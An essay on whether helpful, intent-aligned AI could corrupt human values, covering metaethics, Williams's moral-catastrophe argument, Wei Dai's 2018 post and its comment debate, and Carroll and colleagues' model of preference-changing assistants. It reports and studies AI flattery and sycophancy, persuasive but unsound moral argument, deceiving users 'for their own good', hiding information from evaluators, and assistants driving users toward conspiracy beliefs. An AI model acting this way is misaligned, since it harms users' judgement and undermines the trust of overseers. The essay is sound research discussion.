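# Whether aligned AI could corrupt human values, and whether to pause AI development for moral reasons

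## What the question means and the terms it needs

Most AI safety research is about getting AI systems to do what people want. A smaller body of research is about whether AI systems that serve people faithfully could still make their values worse, or spread false moral beliefs, on such a scale that the result is a disaster nobody intended. Some people who take this possibility seriously have concluded that advanced AI should wait until humanity understands moral questions better. The subject draws on AI research and on moral philosophy, mostly metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true.

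To illustrate the kind of harm, suppose a man is quarrelling with his sister over who should look after their mother. He uses an AI assistant to answer her messages, to put his side clearly and, now and then, to check whether he is being unreasonable. The assistant does all of this well. It has only his account to work from. It finds arguments in his favour because he asked for them, and it phrases its doubts gently because he reacts badly to blunt ones. A year later he argues better but is noticeably worse at seeing when his sister has a point. The assistant followed every instruction and told him nothing false, and he would rate it highly.

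*Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026), which argues from other people's experiments, gives a reason to expect this pattern. People reward agreement more consistently than correction, especially when the correction threatens their identity, status or existing beliefs. Training on approval therefore favours sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Kazeev and Phan add that a model that echoes a misconception also helps to reinforce it.

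### Which danger this is

The assistant in the example is intent-aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its users or operators want. In the debate about corrupted values, "aligned" on its own usually needs this narrow sense, because if it meant "produces good outcomes", an aligned system could not, by definition, corrupt its users. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 articles and found that definitions of alignment were diverse and often shallow, and that some papers gave none. They also observe that autonomous systems may shape human values as well as realise them, and list harm to human values among the main risks in that literature.

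Other dangers get more attention. In an AI takeover, a system pursues aims that its operators do not share and seizes control from them. The system is usually imagined as a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. In criminal misuse, a person has bad aims before using the system. In deliberate manipulation, a party such as a government, an advertiser or the AI system itself sets out to change what other people think or want. The case of the man with the sister differs from all of these because he began with ordinary motives, the system served them, and no one planned the change in him.

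This matters in practice because the usual safeguards address other problems. Corrigible AI, which lets its operators correct it and change its goals, is a defence against takeover. It helps much less when the operators' judgement has deteriorated, since they will correct the system towards their worsened values. Screening out criminals would not exclude the man either. The border with manipulation is admittedly blurred, because a company that trains its AI on approval may foresee the effect on its customers without intending it.

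Helpful AI might corrupt human values through flattery, and the computer engineer Wei Dai described several other ways in 2018. Two terms from machine learning recur in that discussion. A distributional shift is a change from the situations in which a system or a judgement developed to situations unlike them. An adversarial example is an input, found by search, that makes a normally reliable judge give a wrong answer.

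### What "corrupted" could mean

Value corruption is a change in someone's values that they would reject under conditions of reflection they accept as fair. The change in the man in the quarrel would qualify if he would be dismayed at what he had become after spending a quiet week reading both sides of the correspondence. People with different metaethical views can use this definition, but they will disagree about what makes such a change bad and whether the definition covers everything worth worrying about.

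The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines moral realism as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of these claims are true. On this view, values are mistaken when they don't match the moral facts, and a process is corrupting when it moves people further from those facts or damages their ability to find them. Every version of the worry remains possible if realism is true, including the most alarming one, in which a whole civilisation reflects sincerely, reaches agreement and feels satisfied, but is wrong.

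Under realism, "mistaken" and "corrupted" also mean different things. A slaveholder whose opinions never changed has mistaken values, but nothing corrupted them. If a clever speech turned him against slavery, and he would have rejected this change under any reflection he accepted as fair, the change would fit the definition of value corruption, even though a realist would call it an improvement.

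Idealising subjectivism allows people to be wrong about what is valuable without positing independent moral facts. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines it as the view that something is valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, that person would value it after some idealising procedure. Examples of such a procedure are getting all the relevant information and thinking a question through to the end. The "because" means that the idealised person's attitudes make the thing valuable, whereas a realist would say that those attitudes detect its value. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Betty feels passionately about a cause but would reject those feelings if she knew that they came from a wish to impress a friend, so she is mistaken by her own standards. On this view, corrupting people's values means moving them away from what their idealised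 selves would endorse.

Choosing the procedure is difficult. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors and that regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. The book might be brainwashing, or it might offer a more compelling vision of life, but either way she would be sure after reading it that it had opened her eyes. One possible test is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content, since a speaker who can convince you of anything is a suspect influence. But people grow attached to their home towns in much the same way, as Carlsmith points out, and some dangerous messages might work only because of their content.

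The changed person's approval can't settle the matter either. Carlsmith notes that anyone who could brainwash you into wanting only paperclips could probably also make you see the brainwashing as enlightenment. So the "conditions they accept as fair" in the definition of value corruption have to be conditions that the person accepts before the change. Carlsmith also identifies a problem with this reading. It puts people's present opinions about good reflection beyond criticism, and some people would choose procedures that shut out information early. Finding the missing standard for judging those opinions is a task for metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how to tell good reasoning from bad.

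The order in which a person meets arguments may also affect the values they end up with. Wei Dai's essay *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* sets out positions ranging from the view that there are facts about what everyone should value to the view that there are no normative facts at all, even about rationality. Dai is not confident in any of them. Two of the six differ mainly in whether a person's reflection converges. If it does, people can reasonably call the endpoint their real values. If it diverges, the endpoint might depend on the order of the arguments, or on whether the person had coffee beforehand. An assistant that chose the person's reading would then be choosing their values, even if it never lied, and there would be no correct answer to judge the result against.

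Carlsmith suggests that even if the selves a person might become through reflection do not fully converge, few of them would want to maximise helium, and the areas where they agree might deserve deference. For the idealising subjectivist, then, the worry is clear when a change in values depends on deception or ignorance, but unclear when it comes from persuasive and truthful argument. This is a serious gap because capable AI systems could produce a great deal of such argument.

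Relativism leaves the least room for the idea that AI could corrupt human values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines the metaethical version as the view that the truth or justification of moral judgements is relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. In the simplest form of this view, a society's actual values are the only moral standard. If AI systems changed those values, the new ones would become the standard and nobody could call the result a mistake. Critics object that such a view can describe the end of American slavery as moral change but not as moral progress, and it rules out moral decline for the same reason.

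Some of the worry about corruption remains even if relativism is true. A relativist can hold that a society is bound by what its fundamental standards really warrant, and that its members may be wrong about what that is. Kazeev and Phan describe places where bribery is an ordinary way to get things done, so an assistant adapted to local preferences would be under pressure to help users "manage" informal payments. If the deeper standards of such a place condemn favouritism, the assistant is helping people misread their own code, and a relativist can say so. People also have a reason to resist a coming change if the standards they hold now condemn it, though their descendants may have an equally good reason to be glad it happened.

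But the fundamental standards themselves could change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a familiar problem about dissidents, which is that someone who challenges her society's basic standards seems to be automatically wrong, and that is hard to believe. If AI systems remade a society's standards, the last people to hold the old values would be in the same position.

### Williams's case that something is already badly wrong

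In the debate about AI, a moral catastrophe is a very large and lasting loss of value that comes from acting on wrong or corrupted values, whether or not humans go extinct. The philosopher Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, uses the phrase a little differently, to mean serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of society bear responsibility. A single wrongful execution is too small to count, but American slavery qualifies, and Williams thinks it morally stained even people who owned no slaves but bought what slaves produced. He argues that Western society today, and the United States in particular, is probably committing such a catastrophe without knowing it.

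He writes explicitly for fellow moral realists, and he sets aside the view that innocent mistakes are always morally excusable. He supposes that some Nazis sincerely believed they were improving the human condition, but he thinks their lives were still moral failures.

Williams's inductive argument starts from the fact that almost all other societies discriminated oppressively, launched unnecessary wars or sanctioned torture. Many of the people involved seem to have thought well of themselves. The Romans congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Present societies are in much the same position, able to see the progress they have made but not how much remains, so they probably have major blind spots too. Williams concedes that he is no historian and that some generation might get everything right.

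The premise judges the Romans by present values, but it only needs those values to be right about slavery and crucifixion. Present people could be right about both and still be badly wrong about something else. The argument is weaker as a guide to probability. If later societies have learned from earlier ones, the past failure rate overstates the risk today. Williams partly answers this objection. He expects a society without serious moral errors to emerge only from one that had very few left, and his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

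Williams's disjunctive argument does not rely on history. He asks readers to imagine that all their favourite political causes have won, and then to count the ways society could still be wronging something like a million people a year. It might be mistaken about who has moral standing, about what people owe to the distant poor, about punishment, or about what the living owe to later generations. Even small doubts add up when the numbers are large. For example, the United States slaughters about a hundred million pigs a year. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a human, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, this is equivalent to killing a million people a year.

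Williams puts a figure on the general point. Take fifteen independent propositions, each to the effect that some practice is not a moral catastrophe, and suppose 95 per cent confidence in each. The confidence that all fifteen are true is

0.95<sup>15</sup> ≈ 0.46,

so it is more likely than not that at least one is false. He considers this conservative, because a full list would be longer, some items would deserve more than 5 per cent, and some of the possible errors exclude one another. Society cannot be punishing criminals both too harshly and too leniently. Exclusion does raise the total: fifteen mutually exclusive errors at 5 per cent each would give a 75 per cent chance that one of them is real.

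The result depends heavily on its inputs, though. With 99 per cent confidence in each proposition, the chance of at least one error falls to about 14 per cent. Correlation between errors matters even more. If all fifteen propositions could only be false together, because of a single underlying mistake about, say, whose interests count, the chance of any error would be no higher than the original 5 per cent. Real moral errors presumably lie somewhere between that extreme and full independence. Under this argument, fairly modest doubts make a hidden catastrophe a serious possibility, but the claim that one is "more likely than not" depends on numbers that Williams chose for illustration.

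### Why keeping present values is not the safe option

Williams's argument counts against protecting people's current values, even for those who fear that AI will corrupt them. If some present practice is a catastrophe, protecting the values behind it also protects the practice, and some of the changes people would resist are ones they need. His example of what to avoid is the Corwin Amendment, which the United States Congress passed in 1861. If the states had ratified it, it would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked later amendments on the subject. That would have been an attempt at lock-in, a state in which values or institutions become practically impossible to change.

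Kazeev and Phan reach a related conclusion about training, that aligning AI to people's current preferences would reproduce the failures people say they want to escape. They would have developers aim for competence within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They also see the opposite risk, that a system trained to improve outcomes might learn that well-chosen falsehoods work and start deceiving people for their own good. The same risk would apply to an AI that set out on its own initiative to repair its users' morals.

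Williams thinks that guarding against each possible moral error separately will not work either. On many issues, societies could be catastrophically wrong in opposite directions, precautions compete for resources, and nobody can guard against an error that no one has thought of. Doing as little as possible would leave positive duties unmet and the next generation just as ignorant. He recommends that societies speed up intellectual progress, above all in ethics, and stay rich and flexible enough to change course once they find a mistake. He thinks these goals might justify sacrifices on the scale of a war, although he admits that the sacrifices could themselves turn out to be wrongs that someone later has to reverse.

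Williams does not discuss AI, and his advice could support either faster AI development or a delay. AI that helped people find their moral errors sooner would do what he asks. But he also warns that technical knowledge without moral wisdom can do great harm, and asks readers to imagine Genghis Khan with nuclear missiles. A pause, meaning a deliberate halt or delay in developing or deploying more capable AI, could give moral understanding time to catch up. But it would also prolong any present catastrophe that AI might have helped expose.

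The longest delay under discussion is the long reflection, a proposed period, possibly of centuries, for settling what is valuable before making irreversible decisions. How bad such a delay would be depends in part on whose interests count. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist, none of whom would live to see the end of a reflection that lasted centuries. An impersonal view also counts people who may exist in the future, and if there could be enough of them, even a wait that long might be a small sacrifice for getting their world right.

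## Wei Dai's 2018 argument that helpful AI could corrupt human values

Wei Dai, who later called for a pause in AI development, published a short post titled *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* on 16 December 2018 (GreaterWrong, 2018). The first problem is how to stop aligned AIs from accidentally corrupting human values. The second is how people could defend their values against AIs that others use to manipulate them. Much of the detail is in the comments, where AI safety researchers pressed Dai to explain the first problem.

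### The argument, premise by premise

The post gets through its main argument in a paragraph. Set out more slowly, it runs like this:

1. Machine-learning systems tend to go wrong on adversarial examples and under distributional shift.
2. Human value judgements probably go wrong in similar ways.
3. An AI that tries to help people will put them in unfamiliar situations and search for things they like.
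4. So it could trigger errors in their values without anyone intending it, unless its designers find a way to prevent this.

The first premise is the most secure. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues built a toy problem from two spheres in a high-dimensional space, one inside the other, with radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained a network on a million points to tell which sphere a point lay on, and it then made no errors on ten million random samples. But the boundary it had learned was wrong along most of its axes, so it would misclassify some points on each sphere that the random samples had missed. A judge can therefore have an excellent record and still make mistakes that a deliberate search would find.

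*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) raises the possibility that even superintelligent systems will remain vulnerable to adversarial attack. It adds that an aligned system with this flaw would not necessarily be dangerous, especially if it could improve itself and fix the flaw. People can't rewrite their own judgement like that, so if they have the same flaw, they will probably keep it for longer.

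The second premise is plausible, but the evidence discussed here does not establish it. In the post, Dai writes only that there seems to be no reason to expect human values to be free of these problems. In the comments, he adds that a human is also a kind of machine intelligence, made at least partly of modules like those in machine learning and "designed" with little foresight. A comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* cites work on "perceptual wormholes" as a sign that people are not fully robust to adversarial inputs either. But errors in perception don't show that people's values fail in the same way. For values, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Dai's post at the time, pointed to the many different answers people give to hypothetical cases such as the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley would save several people but kill one. Those answers show that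 people disagree about strange cases, but not that anyone's values have failed.

Dai admits that new technologies, including new addictions, would put pressure on human values even without AI. His third premise is that AI would, by default, accelerate such technologies more than people's understanding of how to handle them. He is comparing this outcome with a world without AI, and he allows that aligned AI could make things worse than in that world but still much better than in a world with only unaligned AI.

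### Four routes to corrupted values

Dai first argues that aligned AI could corrupt human values by bringing power or novelty faster than people develop morally. Suppose an aligned AI works out how to copy human minds cheaply because its customers asked for it, and one person makes ten thousand copies of himself in an afternoon before an election. Most people believe that every person should have a vote and that nobody should be able to manufacture a majority. They have never had to choose between these beliefs, so if they applied their values here, they might get what Dai calls "essentially random answers". A confused answer could become a corrupted value if people wrote it into law, built their lives around it and gradually came to believe in it, when a few decades of thought would have led them to a different answer.

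The second route is that AI could give people options that some part of their motivation can't resist. Dai's examples are stronger versions of people's existing addictions to video games and social media. One commenter imagined almost everyone spending their lives in addictive virtual reality, but doubted that such an obvious danger was neglected. Shah imagined a paradise of recreational drugs without side effects, where people seem unlikely to stop and check whether this was what they had wanted.

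Whether addiction corrupts values depends on how it affects the addict's judgement. Someone who plays games until four in the morning and regrets it at breakfast still has her original values but is failing to act on them. The change Dai fears has happened when she no longer sees anything to regret and her earlier self would have been appalled by that. An assistant that follows her requests could contribute to either stage, because it would give her another game when she asked for one at four in the morning.

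The third route starts with an AI trying to find what someone would like most. If it searches many possibilities and keeps the one she rates highest, it may find the one she overrates most. Dai writes that such systems "could in effect be searching for adversarial examples on our value functions". For example, he suggests that many ineffective charities might be adversarial examples for the part of the brain that judges how much our actions help others. A donor who asks an AI to find the cause she would feel best about supporting could end up with a highly effective charity, or with one that has a moving story but does almost nothing to help.

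The fourth route is moral argument that is extremely persuasive and wrong. Dai has in mind arguments that an AI makes honestly, either because people ask for them or because it is trying to help. For example, a man might ask his AI assistant whether he owes anything to people who will live in three hundred years. The assistant tries many lines of reasoning and develops those he finds convincing. He ends up with a twelve-step argument that he owes them nothing, and neither he nor the assistant can see that the seventh step is mistaken.

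An AI can learn what convinces people by watching whether they change their minds. Experimenters have since measured how much AI arguments change people's views. Learning which moral arguments are sound is harder because there is no agreed set of correct answers. An assistant could therefore become very good at persuading people while remaining mediocre at ethics, even if its developers wanted it to be good at both.

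### Does searching for what people like find their mistakes?

The third route can be tested with a simple model. What follows is an illustration with invented numbers, and it assumes that each option has a true value, which not every metaethical view would grant. A person's judgement of an option is

judgement = true value + error,

where true value and error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The AI looks through a number of options and picks the one that the person would judge best.

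The average error of the pick is about 1.09 with 10 options and about 2.29 with 1,000. So the search selects for mistakes, as Dai says, and a wider search finds bigger ones. The person also overestimates the pick by more as the search widens. With 1,000 options, she judges its value to be about 4.58 on average, twice its true value.

But the average true value of the pick rises by exactly as much as the error, from 1.09 to 2.29. A high rating is evidence of both high true value and a large error in the option's favour, and because the two have the same distribution, each accounts for half of the rating on average. The person should not trust her own rating, but she is still much better off with the wider search. If errors were larger but still normally distributed, true value would account for a smaller share of the rating but would still rise as the search widened. On these assumptions,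 the third route leads to disappointment and missed opportunities, and it is hard to see how it would lead to catastrophe.

The result changes when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose one option in a thousand exploits a quirk in the person's judgement, adding 10 to her rating regardless of the option's true value. The table gives the average true value of the pick with and without these tricks.

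| Options searched | Normal errors only | With rare tricks added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.06 |

With 10 options, there is a 1 per cent chance that the list contains a trick, so tricks hardly affect the average. With 1,000 options the chance is 63 per cent, and if there is a trick, the AI almost always picks it. The average rises slightly again at 10,000 options because the list then contains about ten tricks and the AI picks the one judged best. The person is still no better off than with 10 options.

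If errors have no maximum size, even that small recovery can disappear. Suppose the person judges an option at 10. Its true value might be 5 with an error of 5, or 0 with an error of 10. If true values and errors are both normally distributed, the even split is about 70 billion times as likely, because two fairly unusual events are far more probable than one extremely unusual one. If true values stay normal but large errors become rarer only with the fourth power of their size, the all-error explanation is about 17,000 times as likely as the even split. In that case, as the AI searches more options, the highest score rises, but the winning option's true value falls toward that of an option picked at random. Thomas Kwa and co-authors have studied this kind of failure in AI training as "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people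 aim for it.

The third route depends on how human errors are distributed, and Dai has no direct evidence about that. Past experience is a poor guide because people mostly choose between a few options that other people thought up. This corresponds to the top row of the table, where the two columns are almost identical. The model also leaves out some fairly obvious precautions. An AI could stop after 100 options, avoid options whose appeal it can't explain, or let the person live with a choice for a while before making it permanent. Having the same person reconsider would help less, since she would still have the same quirks.

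### Can careful reasoning catch the errors?

One commenter, apparently Shah, thought the analogy between people and machine-learning systems was weaker than it looked. The comments mention a recent podcast interview and work on "the newsletter", and in *Alignment Newsletter 38* (2018) Shah discusses an interview he had just given. He expected people's quick, intuitive value judgements to be "horribly wrong" outside their current environments. But he thought people can also reason explicitly and know something about the limits of their knowledge, so they should be able to notice when they face an adversarial example.

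Dai agreed that explicit reasoning might eventually reach the right judgements, given enough time and friendly people to talk to. He thought it could still be wrong very often in the short or medium run, and that perhaps only a small fraction of people would ever reach them. He also suspected that reasoning has its own adversarial examples, such as very persuasive bad arguments. Intuition and reasoning check each other, and people feel confused when the two disagree. But sometimes both are wrong in the same direction, as in motivated thinking, and sometimes people are so confident in one that it overrules the other. Dai thought Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults could be cases in which people got past these defences in others, and he doubted that the defences would hold against more powerful optimisation.

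Shah agreed on balance that reasoning probably has adversarial examples too, but noted that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the one in which humans evolved, whereas machine-learning systems fail on inputs very close to their training data. If people were as brittle as image classifiers, it would be hard to explain how they came to run hospitals and courts. However, people who build things get regular feedback, such as when a bridge falls down, while moral errors can go unnoticed for centuries, as Williams's examples of slavery and crucifixion suggest.

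Under another of Dai's posts, a user called cousin_it argued that reflection is the danger and low-level instincts are the safety mechanism. His example was a person whose grand theory of society implies that a class of people must die to bring in a golden age, but who feels instinctively that killing so many people is wrong. This objection makes the fourth route look worse, since an AI that supplies people with moral theory would be adding to the less reliable part of their judgement. It also suggests a modest defence, which is to treat strong revulsion as a reason to stop even when the argument seems unanswerable. This defence could also block good changes, because people have felt revulsion at some that turned out to be moral improvements.

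Dai asked whether anyone had tried to protect machine-learning systems by having different kinds check each other. Shah replied, citing conversations rather than published work, that adversarial examples tend to carry over from one deep-learning design to another, so combining several mostly doesn't help. Methods unlike deep learning seemed somewhat more robust. Intuition and reasoning may be different enough to give real protection, but they belong to the same person, who usually wants both to reach the same conclusion.

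### Does the analogy add anything?

Another commenter, who was developing a method for intent alignment, accepted most of Dai's concerns. He agreed that people behave badly on some inputs and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating values. But he questioned the comparison with machine learning. The details of the problem and the available solutions seemed to him quite different from those for security flaws in AI systems, so he asked what the analogy added to a fact that hardly anyone disputed.

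Dai answered that the analogy had changed his estimate of how much human judgement can be trusted. He had thought of people as having something like software bugs, which appear in rare cases. He now thought that people probably behave sensibly only in "a small, hard to define region" of possible situations, and often go wrong in the situations surrounding it. Designers could list the known bugs and work around them if bugs were rare, but if the safe region is small, almost any large change in the world is dangerous, including changes that people have asked for. An analogy can only suggest such a claim, though, because its truth depends on facts about people. The commenter could reasonably accept that human judgement has flaws without accepting that it is mostly flawed.

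They also disagreed about corrigibility. Dai wrote that "in some ways corrigibility is actually opposed to safety", since an AI that defers to its operators also defers to their mistakes. A commenter replied that the AI could defer to someone else, such as an idealised version of its operators, or people in a protected environment. Dai still saw some tension, because idealised humans might not be perfectly safe either. In many situations, Shah would rather trust real people, who have to live with the consequences, than idealised people reasoning about them from somewhere safe and familiar.

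### Can values be wrong about themselves?

One commenter asked what it could mean for human values to have adversarial examples. An image classifier is wrong when it disagrees with people or with the facts about what is in the picture. But the commenter argued that a person's values are what the AI is supposed to match, so there is nothing for them to disagree with. He also doubted that strange situations would produce random preferences. He expected to be indifferent between two completely alien outcomes, and thought that if an argument made him prefer one, it would probably have changed his beliefs about the world rather than his values.

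Dai had no formal definition, but his intuition was that people's value functions make sense only in a small part of the space of possibilities, and that their outputs outside it shouldn't count as anyone's "real values". He thought that values learned in childhood about familiar situations, or values with a deep philosophical justification, seem less arbitrary than a preference caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain. He saw a random extrapolation as more like the preference caused by the cosmic ray. He conceded to the commenter that values probably apply to people's mental models of the world rather than to the world directly, so people might be unable to evaluate a sufficiently alien situation at all.

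Moral realists and idealising subjectivists can both answer this objection, since both allow that people can be mistaken about what is valuable. The objection is strongest against someone who thinks that a person's values are simply whatever she currently prefers, but that view also makes the worry about corruption hard to state. A later commenter made the related point that a change one ethical system regards as corruption is an improvement according to another. He added that in a society of humans and AIs, it would become harder and harder to work out what people would have valued if the AIs had never existed.

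A different commenter posed a dilemma. If nobody could ever identify certain errors in human values, the problem has no solution, because solving it would require identifying them. If people can identify the errors, then their complete values already contain the correction, and an AI with an accurate model of those values would be immune too. The argument's weakness is that identifying an error takes time. A society might need fifty years to see what was wrong with a new practice and only a week to adopt it permanently. An AI that could predict the verdict fifty years early would solve the problem, but it would have to be a good judge of moral reasoning, which is the ability in question.

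### Would a clever aligned AI see the problem coming?

The commenter who doubted that values could be wrong about themselves also objected that an AI aligned with Dai would try hard to avoid corrupting people's values. Dai evidently thinks such corruption is wrong, so the AI would think so too. Since it would be much cleverer than he is, surely it could foresee the danger if he could.

Dai first answered that many other people won't think of the danger or won't care much about it, and that under some approaches to alignment, their AIs would give it only as much weight as they do. He thought this indifference was probably a mistake and that a well-designed AI should help people correct it. But an AI that tries only to do what its user wants has no clear mandate to raise the danger with someone who has never shown interest in it.

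His second answer applies even to a careful user with a careful AI. If technology advances faster than moral understanding, the AI will face many choices that its user's values don't settle. It won't know how to ask about them without risking corruption, because explaining an unfamiliar moral question will almost inevitably influence the answer. A very cautious AI may fail to act or keep choosing inferior options because they seem safe, while one that isn't cautious enough may corrupt the user despite trying hard not to. The commenter replied that the AI could gather more information before deciding, but acknowledged that it might be outcompeted while it waited.

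This second answer assumes that AI will be better at technology than at philosophy. An AI with excellent moral judgement would know which questions to ask and how to ask them fairly, which would remove most of the difficulty. Shah was pessimistic about building one. People have worked on these questions for thousands of years, and he doubted that an AI could correctly improve on that work on its first attempt without human feedback. He hoped instead to train the people who supervise AI to be more cautious and morally humble. He also thought that researchers who expected to improve safety step by step as AI became more capable could leave the problem for later. Dai accepted that this made sense, but wanted them at least to acknowledge that the problem existed and that someone would have to solve it.

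### Other people's AIs

The second problem in Dai's post is that other people's AIs could manipulate a user's values, even if the user's own AI tries to protect them. When AIs have many different owners, each owner has an incentive to shift other people's values in a convenient direction. Dai thinks this kind of attack is easier than defence. An AI can learn manipulation by trial and error, because it can check whether the target has accepted the new values or started behaving in ways more useful to the attacker. Defence requires telling manipulation apart from useful information, and no one knows how to specify the difference. Cutting off all outside contact would prevent manipulation, but it would also end the person's own moral development.

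People with simple, fixed values are easier to defend against attempts to change those values. A man who is certain that only the glory of his god matters can tell his AI to block every message that might change his mind, but someone who thinks she may be wrong about ethics can't do that, because she wants to hear good arguments. Unaligned AIs with simple goals have the same advantage.

Shah initially saw deliberate corruption as one example of a more general danger, that competing superintelligent AIs could do bad things even if each was aligned, much as countries with nuclear weapons can. He didn't see why it deserved special attention, and he preferred to avoid such a competition altogether, though he admitted that this seemed very hard. Dai replied that AIs might be very good at cooperating, perhaps even merging in a verifiable way, which could remove the general danger. But the terms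 of any merger would still reflect how much power each side had beforehand, and people with complex values and real moral doubts would probably have lost power by then, so they would have less say in those terms. In *Alignment Newsletter 38*, Shah called this plausible but said he was not confident either way.

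## A formal model of assistants that change what people want

Dai's argument describes how an assistant could change its user's values, but it leaves open which values the assistant should then serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalised that question in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They begin with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant has to choose between her earlier and later wishes, and it may have helped to shape the later ones. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it could have learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then be truly satisfied, but with an outcome that might have horrified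 her at the start.

### What the model adds

The ordinary model for such problems is the Markov decision process, which describes a decision-maker acting step by step. It consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward function R that gives each step a score. The decision-maker looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total

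R(step 1) + R(step 2) + … + R(step H),

where H is the planning horizon, the number of steps it takes into account. The same R scores every step, so if R represents a person's preferences, the model assumes that they never change.

Carroll and colleagues add a set of cognitive states, which include anything that affects a person's evaluations, such as beliefs, emotions and preferences. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R<sub>θ</sub>, and an action can change the person's cognitive state as well as the world. The model doesn't specify which state's reward function should score each step, so someone has to choose. The choice is harmless if one policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. If no such policy exists, they call the case "normatively ambiguous".

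In the main example, an assistant can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially scores exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores further exposure at 100. If each round is scored by the preferences Bob holds at the time, three rounds of exposure total 100 and three rounds of being left alone total 30, so the assistant does best by converting him.

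### Ten evenings of reading or scrolling

A milder example, with invented numbers, illustrates the disagreement. On each of ten evenings, an assistant offers its user either something to read or a feed of short videos. At first she values an evening of reading at 1 and an evening of the feed at 0.5. One evening of the feed permanently raises the value she places on it to 3, while reading stays at 1.

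| Plan | By the preferences held each evening | By her original preferences | By her final preferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always reading | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always the feed | 27.5 | 5 | 30 |

The 27.5 is the sum of 0.5 for the first evening and 3 for each of the other nine. The feed halved the value of her evenings by her original preferences and tripled it by her final ones, although both versions of her agree about what happened.

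Carroll and colleagues argue that the first column, which records how she valued each evening at the time, settles the matter only if we can add up value over time and compare the scores of earlier and later selves. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. If a 3 from the later user meant no more than a 1 from the earlier one, the feed would total 9.5 and reading would win. Letting the earlier self object more strongly wouldn't help either. If Bob could raise his −100 until it outweighed everything his later self would gain, the later Bob could raise his 100 in reply, and so on without end.

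### Why ordinary training can reward changing the user

Even if developers assume that preferences are fixed, the preferences of the people giving feedback change, so the timing of feedback largely determines which preferences count. A recommender system trained to maximise clicks over time is scored by users' preferences at each moment, so its training resembles the first column of the table. Chatbot developers often ask people to compare finished responses, which is closer to using their final preferences. A chatbot can then score higher by winning over its judges with flattery or by hiding information from them. Training on user approval seems to have contributed to the April 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered users.

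Developers can also learn a person's preferences once and then train an assistant to satisfy that fixed record. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose record of Charlie's preferences dates from a time when he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot might keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have begun to question them. These matches between training methods and columns are approximate and depend on simplifying assumptions.

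Carroll and colleagues say that an assistant influences a person if her preferences evolve differently from how they would have if it had done nothing. This includes accidental side effects, so nobody has to intend the influence. An incentive for influence exists when every optimal policy influences her in this sense.

The planning horizon can create or remove the incentive. If the assistant in the reading example plans one evening ahead, it offers reading, because 1 is more than 0.5. If it plans two evenings ahead, it offers the feed, because 3.5 is more than 2. A strong initial dislike only lengthens the horizon needed. If she scored her first evening of the feed at −100, the feed would still have the higher total over 52 evenings or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two possible sets of preferences and a change that can't be reversed. If the long-run average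 score after the change is higher than any policy could achieve without it, a long enough horizon gives the assistant an incentive to cause the change.

Short horizons have their own problems. A system that plans only one step ahead will serve clickbait, because it ignores the trust it loses afterwards. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. If the user in the example watched the feed once at a friend's house, an assistant planning one evening at a time would serve it to her every evening from then on. A short horizon also rules out good influence that takes many steps, such as teaching someone a difficult subject.

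### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what an assistant should optimise. The table applies them to the reading example, assuming that without the assistant the user would have spent her evenings reading and kept her original preferences.

| Notion | Preferences that count | Choice | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | Those held at each step | Feed | Rewards creating preferences that are easy to satisfy |
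| Final reward | Those held at the end | Feed | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those held at the start | Reading | Can lock in early preferences or make the later self miserable |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each step without the AI | Reading | Gives up on improving them and can still cause harm |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at each step, provided the AI doesn't alter how they evolve | Reading | May allow little besides doing nothing |
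| Myopic reward | Those held now, looking one step ahead | Reading | Still allows clickbait, and limits what the AI can do |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose correctly |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Reading | May allow only doing nothing |

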